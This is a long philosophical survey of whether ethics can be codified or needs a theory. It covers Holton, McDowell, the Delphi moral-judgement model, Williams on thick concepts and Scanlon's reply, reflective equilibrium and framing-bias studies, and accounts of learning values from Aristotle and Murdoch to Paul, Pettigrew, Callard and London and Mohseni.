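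Pekka Väyrynen accepts hedged principles even if no one can state all the exceptions. He argues that such principles may be indispensable for guiding action. If that is right, a person can follow "keep your promises, other things being equal" and learn from it what to look for, even if she can't list the other things.

Mark Lance and Margaret Little compare moral generalisations with "tigers have stripes", which is true even though some tigers have none. On their account, lying is wrong in normal or privileged conditions, and an exception doesn't have to come from a stronger duty. Lying is acceptable in a game of bluff because the rule against it has no point there. This explains the game better than the atomist's claim that lying in it is still slightly wrong. But someone still has to recognise which conditions are normal, so the rule can't be applied mechanically.

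Holton's version is the most exact. He wants every correct verdict to follow by deduction from a principle and the facts, even if no finite set of principles yields them all. Deduction makes this difficult, because adding a premise can never turn a valid argument into an invalid one. If "this is a killing" together with a principle proves that an act is wrong, then it still proves it after we learn that the killing was in self-defence. Holton's solution is to build a clause into the principle:

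1. This is a killing.
2. If an act is a killing, *and that's it*, one shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So one shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle and facts override the ones in this argument. When the killing is in self-defence, a different principle applies, so the third premise is false. The argument is still valid, but it no longer proves its conclusion.

Other arguments need something like this clause too, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a cheat. A utilitarian who lists the pleasures and pains an act will cause can't conclude anything until she adds that the list is complete. Holton's first definition does raise a more technical problem. It would let anyone override a principle by adding an irrelevant truth, such as "grass is green", to a competing principle, and every principle would then be trivially true. He responds that a genuine moral principle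 contains no unnecessary clauses, but admits that he hasn't worked out the details.

His principles are more useful for justifying verdicts than for finding them. Someone who already sees that nothing else in the situation matters can use such a principle to show why the act is wrong. But she needs the sensitivity that McDowell described to know that nothing else matters, because no finite list covers everything she would need to check.

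### A pattern that nobody can use

Moral verdicts could follow a pattern even if no usable rules capture it. Suppose only twenty yes-or-no facts about an act could ever matter morally, such as whether it breaks a promise or causes pain. These facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A table with one line for each combination would give every verdict, so the verdicts would be codifiable in the strict sense. But if there were no shorter way to state them, nobody could learn the table or understand much from it. McDowell would then be right that no sensible set of rules captures what a wise person knows, even though her verdicts would follow a finite pattern.

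One could look for such a pattern by training a computer on people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, training a language model called Delphi to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. The training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained about 1.7 million judgements on everyday situations. Nobody gave Delphi a list of principles, so it had to learn from examples that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

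In the first version of the paper, from 2021, people who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1 per cent of them. The researchers also reported that Delphi had limited cultural awareness and reproduced common social biases. After they put it online, users found that some wordings led it to wrong answers. For example, it approved of committing genocide if that would make everybody happy.

Delphi's successes are evidence that everyday moral judgements follow a pattern. It could not have answered new questions so well if the judgements it was trained on had followed none. A trained model is a finite set of numbers and instructions that a computer applies mechanically. A model whose moral judgements were always right would therefore literally be a moral code, though no person could read it as a set of rules or memorise it.

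But McDowell claimed only that for any code there would be *some* cases in which applying it seems wrong, which is compatible with 92 per cent accuracy or even 99. The question about genocide, which Delphi gets wrong, is just the kind of case he had in mind, but it doesn't prove him right, because a better model can correct that answer.

The experiment also measures agreement with people, not whether those people are right. McDowell was writing about someone who reliably gets things right, and a model that predicts the average American's answer could match a prejudice as easily as an insight. The experiment can't decide between Tsu and his opponents either, because Delphi would get the same score whether it had picked up features that right acts share or how Americans tend to respond to descriptions of acts.

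Chappell points out that any behaviour fits infinitely many rules, so what matters is whether fitting one of them explains anything. McDowell similarly allows that a description of someone's physiology might help us predict what she will do, but it wouldn't be her reason for doing it. A perfect successor to Delphi would pass the test of right verdicts and, in its own way, the test of finite statement. Someone could use it for guidance by asking it what to do. But if she wanted to know why she should miss the party and talk to her friend, she could not find the reason in a table of numbers, whereas the kind person could tell her that her friend is in trouble.

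## Whether ethics needs a theory at all

A kind person who misses a party to comfort a friend doesn't work out what to do from rules. She might still want a general theory to tell her whether her sense of what matters is sound. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that philosophers could not give her one, and that she could think perfectly well without it. His criticism covers utilitarianism but extends well beyond it.

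### What Williams opposed

Williams defines an ethical theory as an account of ethical thought and practice that implies either that there is a general test of whether basic ethical beliefs are correct, or that there can't be one. Utilitarians offer such a test when they ask what would produce the most well-being. So do contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon, who ask whether any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid an act. One theory that rules out such a test holds that having an ethical position just means choosing one and sticking to it.

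Williams rejected both kinds of theory. He thought that people in some cultures might have such tests while people in others had none, and that philosophy could do little to determine how anyone should think about ethics. He called his outlook a scepticism "more about philosophy than it is about ethics".

The philosopher Colin McGinn objects that this goes too far. In *The Alleged Limits of Moral Philosophy*, he grants that Kantian and utilitarian ethics may be too abstract and psychologically unrealistic, but he calls it an unwarranted leap to find the same faults in ethics generally, and asks whether W. D. Ross and Aristotle share them. Williams (1990) has an answer about Aristotle in *Ethics, a matter of style?*, where he says that Aristotle's ethics depends on assumptions about human nature that nobody can now recover. Ross thought that reflective people can simply see that promises bind,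 and he offered no further test, so his list of duties may not count as a theory on Williams's definition. If so, Ross is not a counterexample, but Williams's argument also doesn't apply to much of what other philosophers call moral theory.

Sophie Grace Chappell, who gave the example of Regulus, similarly complains that moral theorists are hunting for a single master factor, such as utility, universalisability or virtue, to explain everything else in ethics. She suspects that they are imitating science, and replies that good scientists respect their data even when the data are messy. She thinks Peter Singer fails to do this in his remarks on infanticide. She also points out that love is central to how people decide what to do but marginal in moral theory. In an extreme case, the early utilitarian William Godwin said he would rescue a benefactor of humanity from a fire before a chambermaid,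 even if the chambermaid were his mother. Chappell would prefer philosophers to study whole ethical outlooks, in which love could have its usual place.

Her objection applies more to monists than to pluralists such as Ross, who lists seven duties rather than a single factor. The comparison with science can also support Singer. Scientists discard observations when they have reason to think an instrument is faulty, and Singer would say he has reasons to distrust common reactions to infanticide. Whether that distrust is justified depends on how reliable such reactions are.

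### Thick and thin concepts

Williams thought theorists had been working with the wrong words. If Ann hears only that Bob did something wrong, she has no idea what he did, but if she hears that he was cruel, she knows he made someone suffer and has a reason to condemn it. Williams called concepts such as cruelty, cowardice, treachery and gratitude *thick*, because facts guide their use and the concepts give people reasons to act. *Thin* concepts, such as right, wrong and good, have far less content.

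Williams saw no reason to expect that a neutral description would pick out the same acts as a thick concept such as cruelty. Without such a description, the concept cannot be split into a neutral part and a separate judgement that the acts are bad. Some acts that cause pain are cruel and others, such as setting a broken leg, are not, and a person has to understand the point of calling acts cruel before she can sort new cases.

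Williams also thought that people who share a thick concept can know things by using it. A good adviser, for example, might show you that your plan would be a betrayal when you hadn't noticed. He found no such expertise for thin concepts, and was chilled by the idea of someone whose only qualification was a doctorate in moral philosophy making life-and-death decisions in a hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on his view, a society that loses a thick concept also loses the knowledge that went with it. He thought we have too few ethical ideas, whereas theorists tend to suspect we have too many, some of them mere prejudices.

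Williams thought people could criticise their practices without doing so systematically. Theorists look for very general considerations with little content, so that they can treat many reasons as applications of a few. Williams wanted people to draw on as much shared understanding of the particular issue as they could find. If an employer refuses to hire women, a theorist might object that he does not apply his reasons equally to everyone. Williams thought this objection hardly addresses what is wrong with sexism, and that we learn more by asking whose interests the policy serves and whether anyone would believe the employer's stated reasons if they didn't serve those interests.

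This view rests on the claim that a person can examine any of her ethical attitudes, but not all of them at once from outside, because she needs some of them to judge the rest.

The difficulty is that different societies have different thick concepts. In *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, Thomas discusses an example in which some boys set fire to a cat. The philosopher David Wiggins said there is nothing else to think but that this is cruel. Williams agreed that this is so for anyone who uses the concept of cruelty, but said nothing in the situation could bring someone who lacked the concept to adopt it. He doubted that all societies share a core set of thick concepts that could settle such disagreements.

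Someone who relies on her own community's concepts may have trouble criticising the community. Williams himself made this point in 1990 against followers of Wittgenstein, who he thought risked an inarticulate conservatism. He hoped for a view that accepted the importance of thick concepts and still allowed radical criticism. The New York Review of Books noted that his limited conception of philosophy gives readers no general answer about how their practices should develop once they give up theories.

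At least one argument suggests that thick concepts can support radical conclusions. In *Theory vs Anti-Theory in Ethics*, Cullity summarises a 1994 paper in which he argued that it is wrong for affluent people not to contribute to international aid. He appealed only to the reasoning typical of kind and just people, and used no theory to justify it. His conclusion does not defend how most affluent people live, since it seems to rule out practically every source of personal satisfaction. But Cullity does not think his argument counts against theories, and in another paper he replies to Williams's argument that we should reject them all.

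### Scanlon's reply

Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, doubts that the contrast is as sharp as Williams needs. Theorists regularly use concepts such as consent, well-being and privacy, which have plenty of factual content. A concept's factual content is also a virtue only if it is the right content. Some thick concepts presuppose racist views, so we need reasons for using one set of concepts and not another.

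Scanlon thinks that a theory of right and wrong can supply some of these reasons, and his example is encouraging. He considers principles for how to behave when we have led others to expect something, and explains the duty to keep a promise by asking which of these principles people could reasonably reject. This also explains when a promise lapses. If keeping it would be an enormous burden that nobody could have foreseen, and the other person has little at stake, she could not reasonably object to an exception. She may even want one, since people would otherwise be reluctant to promise anything. Someone who accepts this explanation can go on making promises and using the word "promise" as before.

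Scanlon does not claim that every thick concept works this way. A man may keep his word because breaking it would be dishonourable, and his idea of honour may have more to do with the kind of person he wants to be than with what he owes to others. Scanlon thinks we can ask whether such an ideal is consistent with morality and worth valuing, but he doubts that the answers would amount to a theory.

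Scanlon also accepts Williams's point that nobody can step outside all their evaluative attitudes, but he doesn't accept that justification must therefore end in facts about which attitudes people have. Someone who asks whether honour is worth caring about can't answer the question by noting that her upbringing disposes her to care about it. This seems the right reply to Williams, though it leaves Scanlon defending a theory of only part of ethics, since nobody could use his account of promises to judge how good a life is.

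### Where the demand for system gets its authority

If reason itself doesn't require ethical thought to be systematic, one may wonder why so many people feel that it should be. Cueni and Queloz, in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, answer by looking for the practical needs that such a demand serves. They mean the demand that people state their values as principles, make them consistent and be able to justify them in argument. Their derivation runs as follows:

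1. People have many values, which conflict, so people who live together need a way to settle conflicts without violence.
2. Settling them effectively requires someone with the power to enforce decisions.
3. This power will breed resentment unless people can regard it as legitimate.
4. In modern liberal societies, few people still accept appeals to a higher authority such as God, so decisions have to come from reasonable and impartial judgement.
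5. In a small community, people may trust an official's judgement because they know her. In a large one, they need some other way to check it.
6. So officials should decide by principles that they can state, apply consistently and justify to the people affected.

The derivation explains why public office may require explicit principles when private life doesn't. Suppose a housing officer gives the last flat to one family and turns another away. The second family doesn't know her and has to live with her decision, so it can fairly ask what principle she used and whether she applied it to everyone. She doesn't need a published policy to spend Saturday with one friend and not another.

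Even the officer doesn't need an ethical theory. Cueni and Queloz point out that the demand varies with who has to decide, which cases they face and to whom they must justify themselves. In its strongest form, everyone would have to settle every conceivable case consistently, in terms anyone could understand. Utilitarians and Kantians attempt something close to this. But the derivation supports only the claim that public authorities should settle the cases that actually arise, consistently with past cases and in terms their own community can understand. The US Supreme Court does roughly this. It takes only cases that meet certain procedural conditions, and tries to decide as little as possible about future ones.

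Williams described people who could reasonably aim at a full ethical theory. They are committed to living together, care more about agreeing than about expressing their different outlooks, and want publicly stated principles that will also resolve later conflicts between those principles. No actual democracy is like this, because citizens usually settle for procedures such as majority rule, which produce decisions many of them think are wrong.

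Cueni and Queloz think that in private life the demand for justification has a drawback as well as some benefits. Williams wrote that a worthwhile life requires people to "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". Someone who had to justify each of her attachments in general terms might keep only those she could explain. Williams saw this danger in the husband's "one thought too many".

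The line between public and private is less clear than the example of the housing officer suggests. A father who pays for one child's education and not the other's holds no public office, but the second child can reasonably ask him for a consistent reason. Knowing him well may make her more suspicious of his reasons. Cueni and Queloz can allow for this because they treat the demand for consistency as a matter of degree.

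A theorist's more basic objection is that the derivation concerns how people make and justify decisions, while she may want a standard of right action, not a guide. People may have first needed arithmetic for trade and taxes, but that doesn't limit what mathematicians can properly ask about numbers. From the practical need for system in public life, we can conclude only that other people have no duty to live by whatever the theorist finds, not that the search for an explanation should stop there.

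### Theory against prejudice

Martha Nussbaum thinks that private people need theories too. *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory* opens with Immanuel Kant's remark that innocence is glorious but easily led astray, so that even wisdom needs science to make its precepts last. Many people already live by crude theories about race, sex or money, and Nussbaum thinks it takes good theories to drive out bad ones. As Cueni and Queloz report her argument, Bernard Williams writes as though people without theories would be like him, self-critical and alert to distortions in their own experience. Nussbaum adds that people need a check on selfish desires, and that ethical ideas have to take a definite form before they can shape laws and institutions.

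Cueni and Queloz agree that these needs are real but think that something less than a theory can meet them. Someone who thinks carefully can notice, without a theory, that a commitment to avoiding unnecessary suffering conflicts with supporting industrial meat production. They accept that someone who wants to change the law needs clear principles, though not a complete system.

This is convincing when the inconsistency is easy to see. But a prejudiced person often has a consistent outlook, and close attention to particulars will not help him if he sees them through the prejudice. A general principle at least gives other people a standard to hold him to. He can also misapply a principle or adopt a bad one, though, and Nussbaum's own examples of crude theories illustrate how theories can entrench prejudice.

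Brad Hooker argues for theory in *Theory vs anti-theory in ethics* (2012), a chapter in a collection on Williams, and more fully in his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). In the book, he argues that a good moral theory should fit the convictions we hold after careful reflection, identify a principle that explains and impartially justifies them, and help with questions we are unsure about. The last requirement is the most useful against Williams. People whose thick concepts have nothing definite to say about a new problem, such as how much to sacrifice for generations far in the future, have to extend their judgements somehow. A principle that explains the judgements they are sure of is a reasonable place to start, provided the new cases are like the old ones.

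### Correcting theory and judgement by each other

Hooker's requirement that a theory fit our considered convictions comes from a method that John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. It has three stages:

1. A person collects her considered judgements, which are those she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer.
2. She looks for principles that would explain them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until they fit.

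Suppose someone accepts the principle that one should always save as many lives as possible, but also judges that a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients. She may add an exception that forbids using people as means. But the exception has implications for other cases, and if she can't accept those, she will have to revise the principle again. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed, she also checks her principles against background theories, such as theories of what persons are and how people acquire their moral beliefs.

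Critics of reflective equilibrium ask why considered judgements should have any authority at the start. A slave owner could make his principles fit his judgements and still believe in slavery. The wide version of the method gives some protection, since he would have to consider that he came to this belief while profiting from slavery. But it can't guarantee that he will give the belief up, and the method contains no judgement-free evidence to force him to.

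Williams thought that philosophers who wanted to understand conflicts of value should look for a different equilibrium from Rawls's, one that people achieve in practice between private feeling and public order. The two aims are compatible, because a person can use Rawls's method to decide what to think about surgeons and still doubt that all her convictions should fit into one system.

### Philosophers' judgements under test

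Reflective equilibrium would be hard to defend if considered judgements depended on irrelevant details. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether they do by varying the order in which people read pairs of moral cases. The participants were more than 300 professional philosophers and larger groups of other academics and non-academics. In one familiar pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. The bystander can turn the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person in the first case, and can push a man into its path in the second.

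Most people think pushing is worse, but people who read about pushing first were more likely to rate the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

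In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers and other academics on a problem adapted from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save exactly 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the original 1981 experiment, 72 per cent chose the certain option when its description said that 200 people would be saved, but only 22 per cent chose it when the description said that 400 would die. The wording affected philosophers at least as much as other academics. The effects were no smaller among those who said they were experts on the issues, or among people whom the experimenters made wait and encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case.

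Later studies found somewhat milder effects. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested expert ethicists for five known biases and found that some affected them too, though in some cases slightly less than they affected laypeople. Kelsey McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, mostly on ordinary people, in which the wording stressed either gains or losses. The average effect on moral judgements was 0.50 standard deviations, or about 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect of 0.22 is a real bias, but it leaves most judgements unchanged. The average person who reads one wording gives a higher rating than about 59 per cent of those who read the other.

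The disease problem gives some support to the idea that people need theories to keep their judgement consistent. A utilitarian who counts deaths gets the same answer under either description, but so does anyone who subtracts 200 from 600, which requires no ethical theory. The 2015 study does, however, cast doubt on the hope that people will notice such equivalences just by thinking carefully.

The trolley cases are harder for theorists, because they test theories against judgements like these. Suppose two principles disagree about five cases, one of them is right about all five, and a person judges each case correctly 80 per cent of the time. If her errors are independent, at least three of her judgements will favour the right principle about 94 per cent of the time. So a principle can be more reliable than any single judgement that supports it. But if one influence makes all five judgements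 right or wrong together, the figure stays at 80 per cent, and the 2012 shift in philosophers' principles suggests that errors about cases lead to errors in principles. The calculation also assumes that a single principle covers all five cases, which particularists deny.

Williams could reply that the trolley cases contain little detail, and that the 2012 experiment asked people only how morally good or bad each act was. People might be more consistent when they judge whether a friend's remark was cruel. An opponent of theory who relies on judgement needs this to be true, but these experiments give no evidence for it.

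A principle can be worth having if it keeps decisions stable, even if it is no more accurate than good judgement. A housing officer who has just read a shocking application may judge the ordinary one after it differently. The second applicant has good reason to want a written rule that doesn't depend on the order of the files, even if the rule is a little cruder than the officer's judgement at its best.

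## How people learn what is valuable

A written rule can make a housing officer's decisions consistent, but someone must first know which facts about the applicants matter. Many opponents of formal theories think people learn this from experience, but they describe this learning differently. Aristotle thinks practice trains people to see what a situation calls for, and Iris Murdoch thinks people see more when their attention is just. John Stuart Mill and John Dewey treat experience as evidence for or against judgements of value. Agnes Callard describes people who work to acquire a value they do not yet have. An argument for one of these views may not support the others.

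### Upbringing and practice

Aristotle says people learn virtue as they learn a craft. They become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. This sounds circular if only a just person can act justly. Aristotle answers that a child can do what a just person would do by following instructions, much as a pupil can write a correct sentence with a teacher's help. She acts justly in the full sense only when she knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and does it from a settled character. Practice gradually changes what she enjoys, and Aristotle takes this as the sign that the training has worked. Someone who goes without a second helping but resents it is not yet temperate.

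Aristotle thought that young people could be good at mathematics but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases and people need time to meet enough of them. So he advised listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say.

Jonathan Dancy relies on Aristotle to explain how people learn what is valuable. He thinks a successful moral education gives people the ability to see what matters, and that for people who are past educating "there is no real remedy". *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* (Jackson, 2016) points out that Dancy never describes this education, and Brad Hooker doubts that anyone who rejects moral principles could describe it.

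Jackson uses Dewey's account of habit to explain how people learn what is valuable. A habit is an acquired readiness to respond, and it affects what a person notices even when she isn't acting on it. Someone who walks everywhere and someone who uses a wheelchair will see different parts of the same street as within easy reach, without consulting a rule. Jackson thinks children learn kindness in a similar way. At his daughter's church, children raise money to buy livestock for families in need. They find out what the families lack, choose suitable animals and organise the fundraising, while other people correct or confirm their ideas. Later they are quicker to notice what someone needs.

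This makes it believable that people can learn to see what matters without memorising principles. They may still learn some principles, since an adult helping with the project might well say "ask the family first". Children also pick up whatever habits their community has, and Jackson's account explains how they learn snobbery just as well as how they learn kindness.

Onora O'Neill worries that without principles, moral knowledge would rest on "mere, sheer perception", which would leave people who disagree with nothing to say to each other. In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith, 2006), Benedict Smith calls this picture a caricature. Seeing that a girl is shy takes more than eyesight, because the observer has to use concepts built up from earlier cases. That seems right, and it means that people who disagree can discuss whether "shy" is the right word.

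### Murdoch's mother-in-law

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and tiresomely childish. The mother hides her opinion and always behaves well. Murdoch adds that the couple may have moved abroad, so that the mother gets no new evidence. But she admits to herself that she is conventional, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than childish.

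Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who located the moral life in choices and outward acts. The mother behaves as she did before and applies no new principle, yet she seems to have done something morally important. Murdoch calls what she does "attention", a word she took from Simone Weil, by which she means a just and loving look at a real person.

Murdoch knew that someone might say the mother was deceiving herself. The best reason to think she has learned something is that she found a specific fault in her earlier view. Jealousy would have made her see the young woman as childish whether or not she was, and the mother can know this without first deciding what her daughter-in-law is like. But affection distorts too, and a mother who badly wanted peace in the family might talk herself into seeing cruelty as high spirits. Murdoch stipulates that this mother looks justly, but a real mother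 would have to check her new view, perhaps by asking how the young woman treats other people.

A utilitarian can accept everything in the example. The mother was wrong about a person, and utilitarians also need to see people accurately if they want to make them happy. The example is a problem only for those who think a theory could replace this kind of attention.

### Mill's judges and Mill's breakdown

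Mill gave experience a more formal role. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who know both prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality. He hoped in this way to avoid ranking the oyster's endless faint pleasure above a human life.

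The test depends on who counts as knowing both pleasures. Mill admitted that many people who loved poetry or ideas when young later give them up for easier pleasures. He replied that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones, and compared that capacity to a tender plant that dies without nourishment. This may often be true, but he needs a way to tell a lost capacity from a change of mind without assuming which pleasure is better. Sometimes he can tell. If a retired violinist plays as well as ever and is still moved by what she plays, but prefers her garden, she hasn't lost the capacity, so her preference should count.

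In an article of 1991, *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads Mill's own life as a test of a theory of value. Mill's father had educated him from early childhood on Bentham's principles. In 1826, aged twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. He was depressed for months. He began to recover when a passage in a French writer's memoirs moved him to tears, and later found lasting help in Wordsworth's poems. Anderson's argument runs roughly like this:

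1. Mill lived by Bentham's theory about as fully as anyone could.
2. If the theory had been adequate, this life should have satisfied him.
3. It did not, and the theory gave him no good explanation of his misery and no way out of it.
4. The view Mill came to hold, which distinguished higher from lower pleasures and gave the cultivation of feeling a central place, explained both the breakdown and the recovery.
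5. So his experience counts in favour of the later view and against Bentham's.

Bentham could reply that his theory also implies that a miserable life is going badly, which is what Mill found, so the experiment refuted a method of making people happy but not hedonism as a standard. One person's life is also weak evidence, since a strict father and years of overwork might have produced the same breakdown under any theory. The fourth step is the strongest part of Anderson's reading, because it compares two theories by how well each explains what happened. But the one that explains it better is still a theory, and Mill remained a utilitarian for the rest of his life.

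### Dewey's hypotheses

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey extended the idea of an experiment to value judgements. He distinguished prizing something, which is caring about it, from appraising it, which is judging that it is worth caring about. He thought an appraisal includes a prediction about what will happen if we act on it, so we can test it. Someone who judges that a quieter job would be better for her can take one, see what she gains and loses, and find out whether she still wants it.

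John Dewey borrowed an example from an essay by Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house with pigs in it burns down. They like it so much that they begin burning down houses to get more. They are right that roast pork is delicious, but they make the mistake of judging the end apart from the means. A person who learns what she must do or give up to achieve her ends may reasonably stop wanting some of them.

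A critic will ask what counts as a successful result, because the experiment can change the standard by which a person judges it. Someone who tries a quiet job may come to like quiet, whereas a thermometer keeps the same scale at any temperature. Dewey replied that inquiry starts from a definite trouble, such as exhaustion, and that we can ask whether the new arrangement removed it. This test works for exhaustion, but less well when the experience changes what the person regards as trouble.

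### Paul on becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are so new that people cannot judge their value beforehand. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if only having it can teach a person what it is like, and *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences. Her main example, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), is a couple who decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. The argument goes as follows:

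1. To choose rationally in this way, a person must estimate how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for her, at least approximately.
2. Having a first child is unlike any experience she has had, so she cannot know beforehand what it is like.
3. She therefore cannot know which emotions, beliefs and desires it will give her, or how intense they will be.
4. So she cannot assign even an approximate value to what being a parent will be like for her.
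5. That value may be large enough, in either direction, to outweigh everything else she cares about.
6. So she cannot rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what she thinks it would be like.

The second premise rests on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Before that, she could not have said whether seeing it would delight or frighten her.

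Paul thinks other people's descriptions do not help. If you have never tasted Marmite, hearing that Vegemite resembles it does not teach you how Vegemite tastes, and looking after a nephew is not enough like having your own child to teach you what that is like. More cautious decision rules fail too. A diner who wants to avoid the worst possible meal can use her memories of bad fish, but someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite does not know how bad the worst case is.

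Someone deciding whether to have a child could ignore her own feelings and go by statistics. Paul reports that many studies at the time found lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home, though the results were mixed. But Paul finds it bizarre for someone who has always thought a child would make her happy to stay childless purely because of such averages. Paul's conclusion covers only choices based on what parenthood would be like, and she allows that people may choose for other reasons, as farmers did when they needed more workers. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) mentions a related reply, that some of what makes parenthood meaningful is objective and a childless person can understand it in advance.

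The step from the third premise to the fourth is doubtful. Someone who has never had a kidney stone does not know what the pain is like, but she knows enough to avoid it. Paul can answer that nearly everyone agrees about kidney stones, whereas parents disagree about parenthood. But then a childless person's difficulty looks like ordinary uncertainty, which decision theory can handle.

### Pettigrew's reply

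Richard Pettigrew takes this line. In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017), he treats a person's future valuation of parenthood as one more fact she is unsure about. He considers someone deciding whether to adopt, and supposes, to keep things simple, that parents fall into three groups. For 30 per cent of them being a parent is worth −12, for 60 per cent it is worth 3, and for 10 per cent it is worth 10. If she has no better evidence about herself and is sure her application would succeed, the expected value of applying is

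0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If staying childless is worth 0, she should not apply, even though 70 per cent of parents are glad they did. She can work this out without knowing what parenthood is like, because she only needs to know how much she might value it.

Paul objects that a choice made this way is inauthentic, because the person defers to data about strangers. Pettigrew answers that the person uses the data as evidence about *her own* future values, rather than letting the majority decide what she should value. This seems a good answer. The philosopher Sarah Moss raised the harder problem of which strangers to count. Suppose that among adoptive parents with plenty of family support, the shares are 15, 70 and 15 per cent. The expected value is then −1.8 + 2.1 + 1.5 = 1.8, and she should apply. But as Pettigrew says, this problem is not special to new experiences, because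 a doctor choosing a treatment from trial results also faces it.

None of this deals with experiences that change what a person values. Suppose Ann now considers life as a parent 4 units worse than life without children, but would consider it 6 units better once she had a child. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) explains Pettigrew's later proposal to add up the weighted utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. If Ann's present and future selves count equally, parenthood is better overall, at ½ × (−4) + ½ × 6 = 1. If her present self gets 70 per cent of the weight and her future self 30 per cent, it is worse, at −2.8 + 1.8 = −1. So the choice depends on how much weight she owes her present self, which the calculation does not determine.

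Randell raises a different objection, to Pettigrew's method of measuring utilities by asking which gambles a person would exchange for a sure outcome. Mountaineers value a climb partly because it is dangerous, and a teacher who still cares about her pupils after twenty years may be proud of that partly because she could have stopped caring. If risk is part of what makes an outcome valuable, a guaranteed version is a different outcome, and the method measures the wrong thing. Diamond's coin toss raised a similar problem, because the value of getting the prize also seemed to depend on how it came about.

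### Callard's aspirants

Paul describes a person who changes all at once, while Callard is interested in people who change slowly and on purpose. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) starts from the difference between valuing something and believing that it is valuable. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her. To value it, she would also have to respond to it emotionally, see it as giving her reasons to act, and think these reactions appropriate.

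Callard then contrasts two changes in her own life. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, she gave up vegetarianism because refusing their food conflicted with being a good guest. She calls this self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and could see what the change was for. Her decision to study Classics at Berkeley is her example of aspiration. If someone had asked what she hoped to get out of it, she could only have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. Along the way she began to see what was good about the subject, and felt grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts.

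It is hard to say what reason an aspirant acts on. If her reason comes from values she already has, she is only cultivating herself, but she can't yet act from the new value because she doesn't fully have it. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard proposes a special kind of reason that anticipates the value. Her example is a student who takes a music class in order to come to love music. The student may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, so she is not yet a music lover. But she would refuse an easy route to a good grade that taught her nothing about music, so she doesn't just want the grade. Callard thinks the student has one reason with two sides, one that appeals to the person she is now and another that belongs to the person she is trying to become.

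Katsafanas (2019), in his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain how people come to value something. He used to hate running, but he kept at it because he liked being outdoors and clearing his head. Running got easier, he noticed more things to like about it, and he came to love it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons at each stage, though the reasons changed. He also points out that people seldom fully understand what they are doing, and that all of Callard's aspirants have models to follow. The music student, for example, can see that people she respects love music, and try to find out why. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson complains that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire for them.

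Katsafanas seems right about the reasons, but his example of the runner still supports the part of Callard's account that matters most for theories of value. Before he started, the runner could not have listed everything that would make running worthwhile for him, and he could not have found out by thinking harder about what he already wanted.

### A theorem about refining one's values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) brings part of this into decision theory. Standard theorems show that, under certain conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational person's expected utility. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for learning about one's own values.

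They represent refinement as splitting an option. Suppose Ann thinks a career in medicine is worth 6 and one in law 5. She has not yet distinguished hospital medicine from general practice, or asked herself what she would want from each. The model makes two assumptions about her state of mind:

1. Reflection: the value she now puts on medicine equals the value she expects it to have, on average, once she has thought it through.
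2. Uncertainty: she thinks it possible that the two kinds of medicine will turn out to differ in value for her.

Suppose she would be equally likely to end up in either kind if she simply chose medicine. She thinks there is a quarter chance that hospital work will turn out to be worth 8 and general practice 4, a quarter chance of the reverse, and a half chance that both are worth 6. The average is 6 in every case, so reflection holds. But after refining she can pick the better kind, which gives her

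¼ × 8 + ¼ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7.

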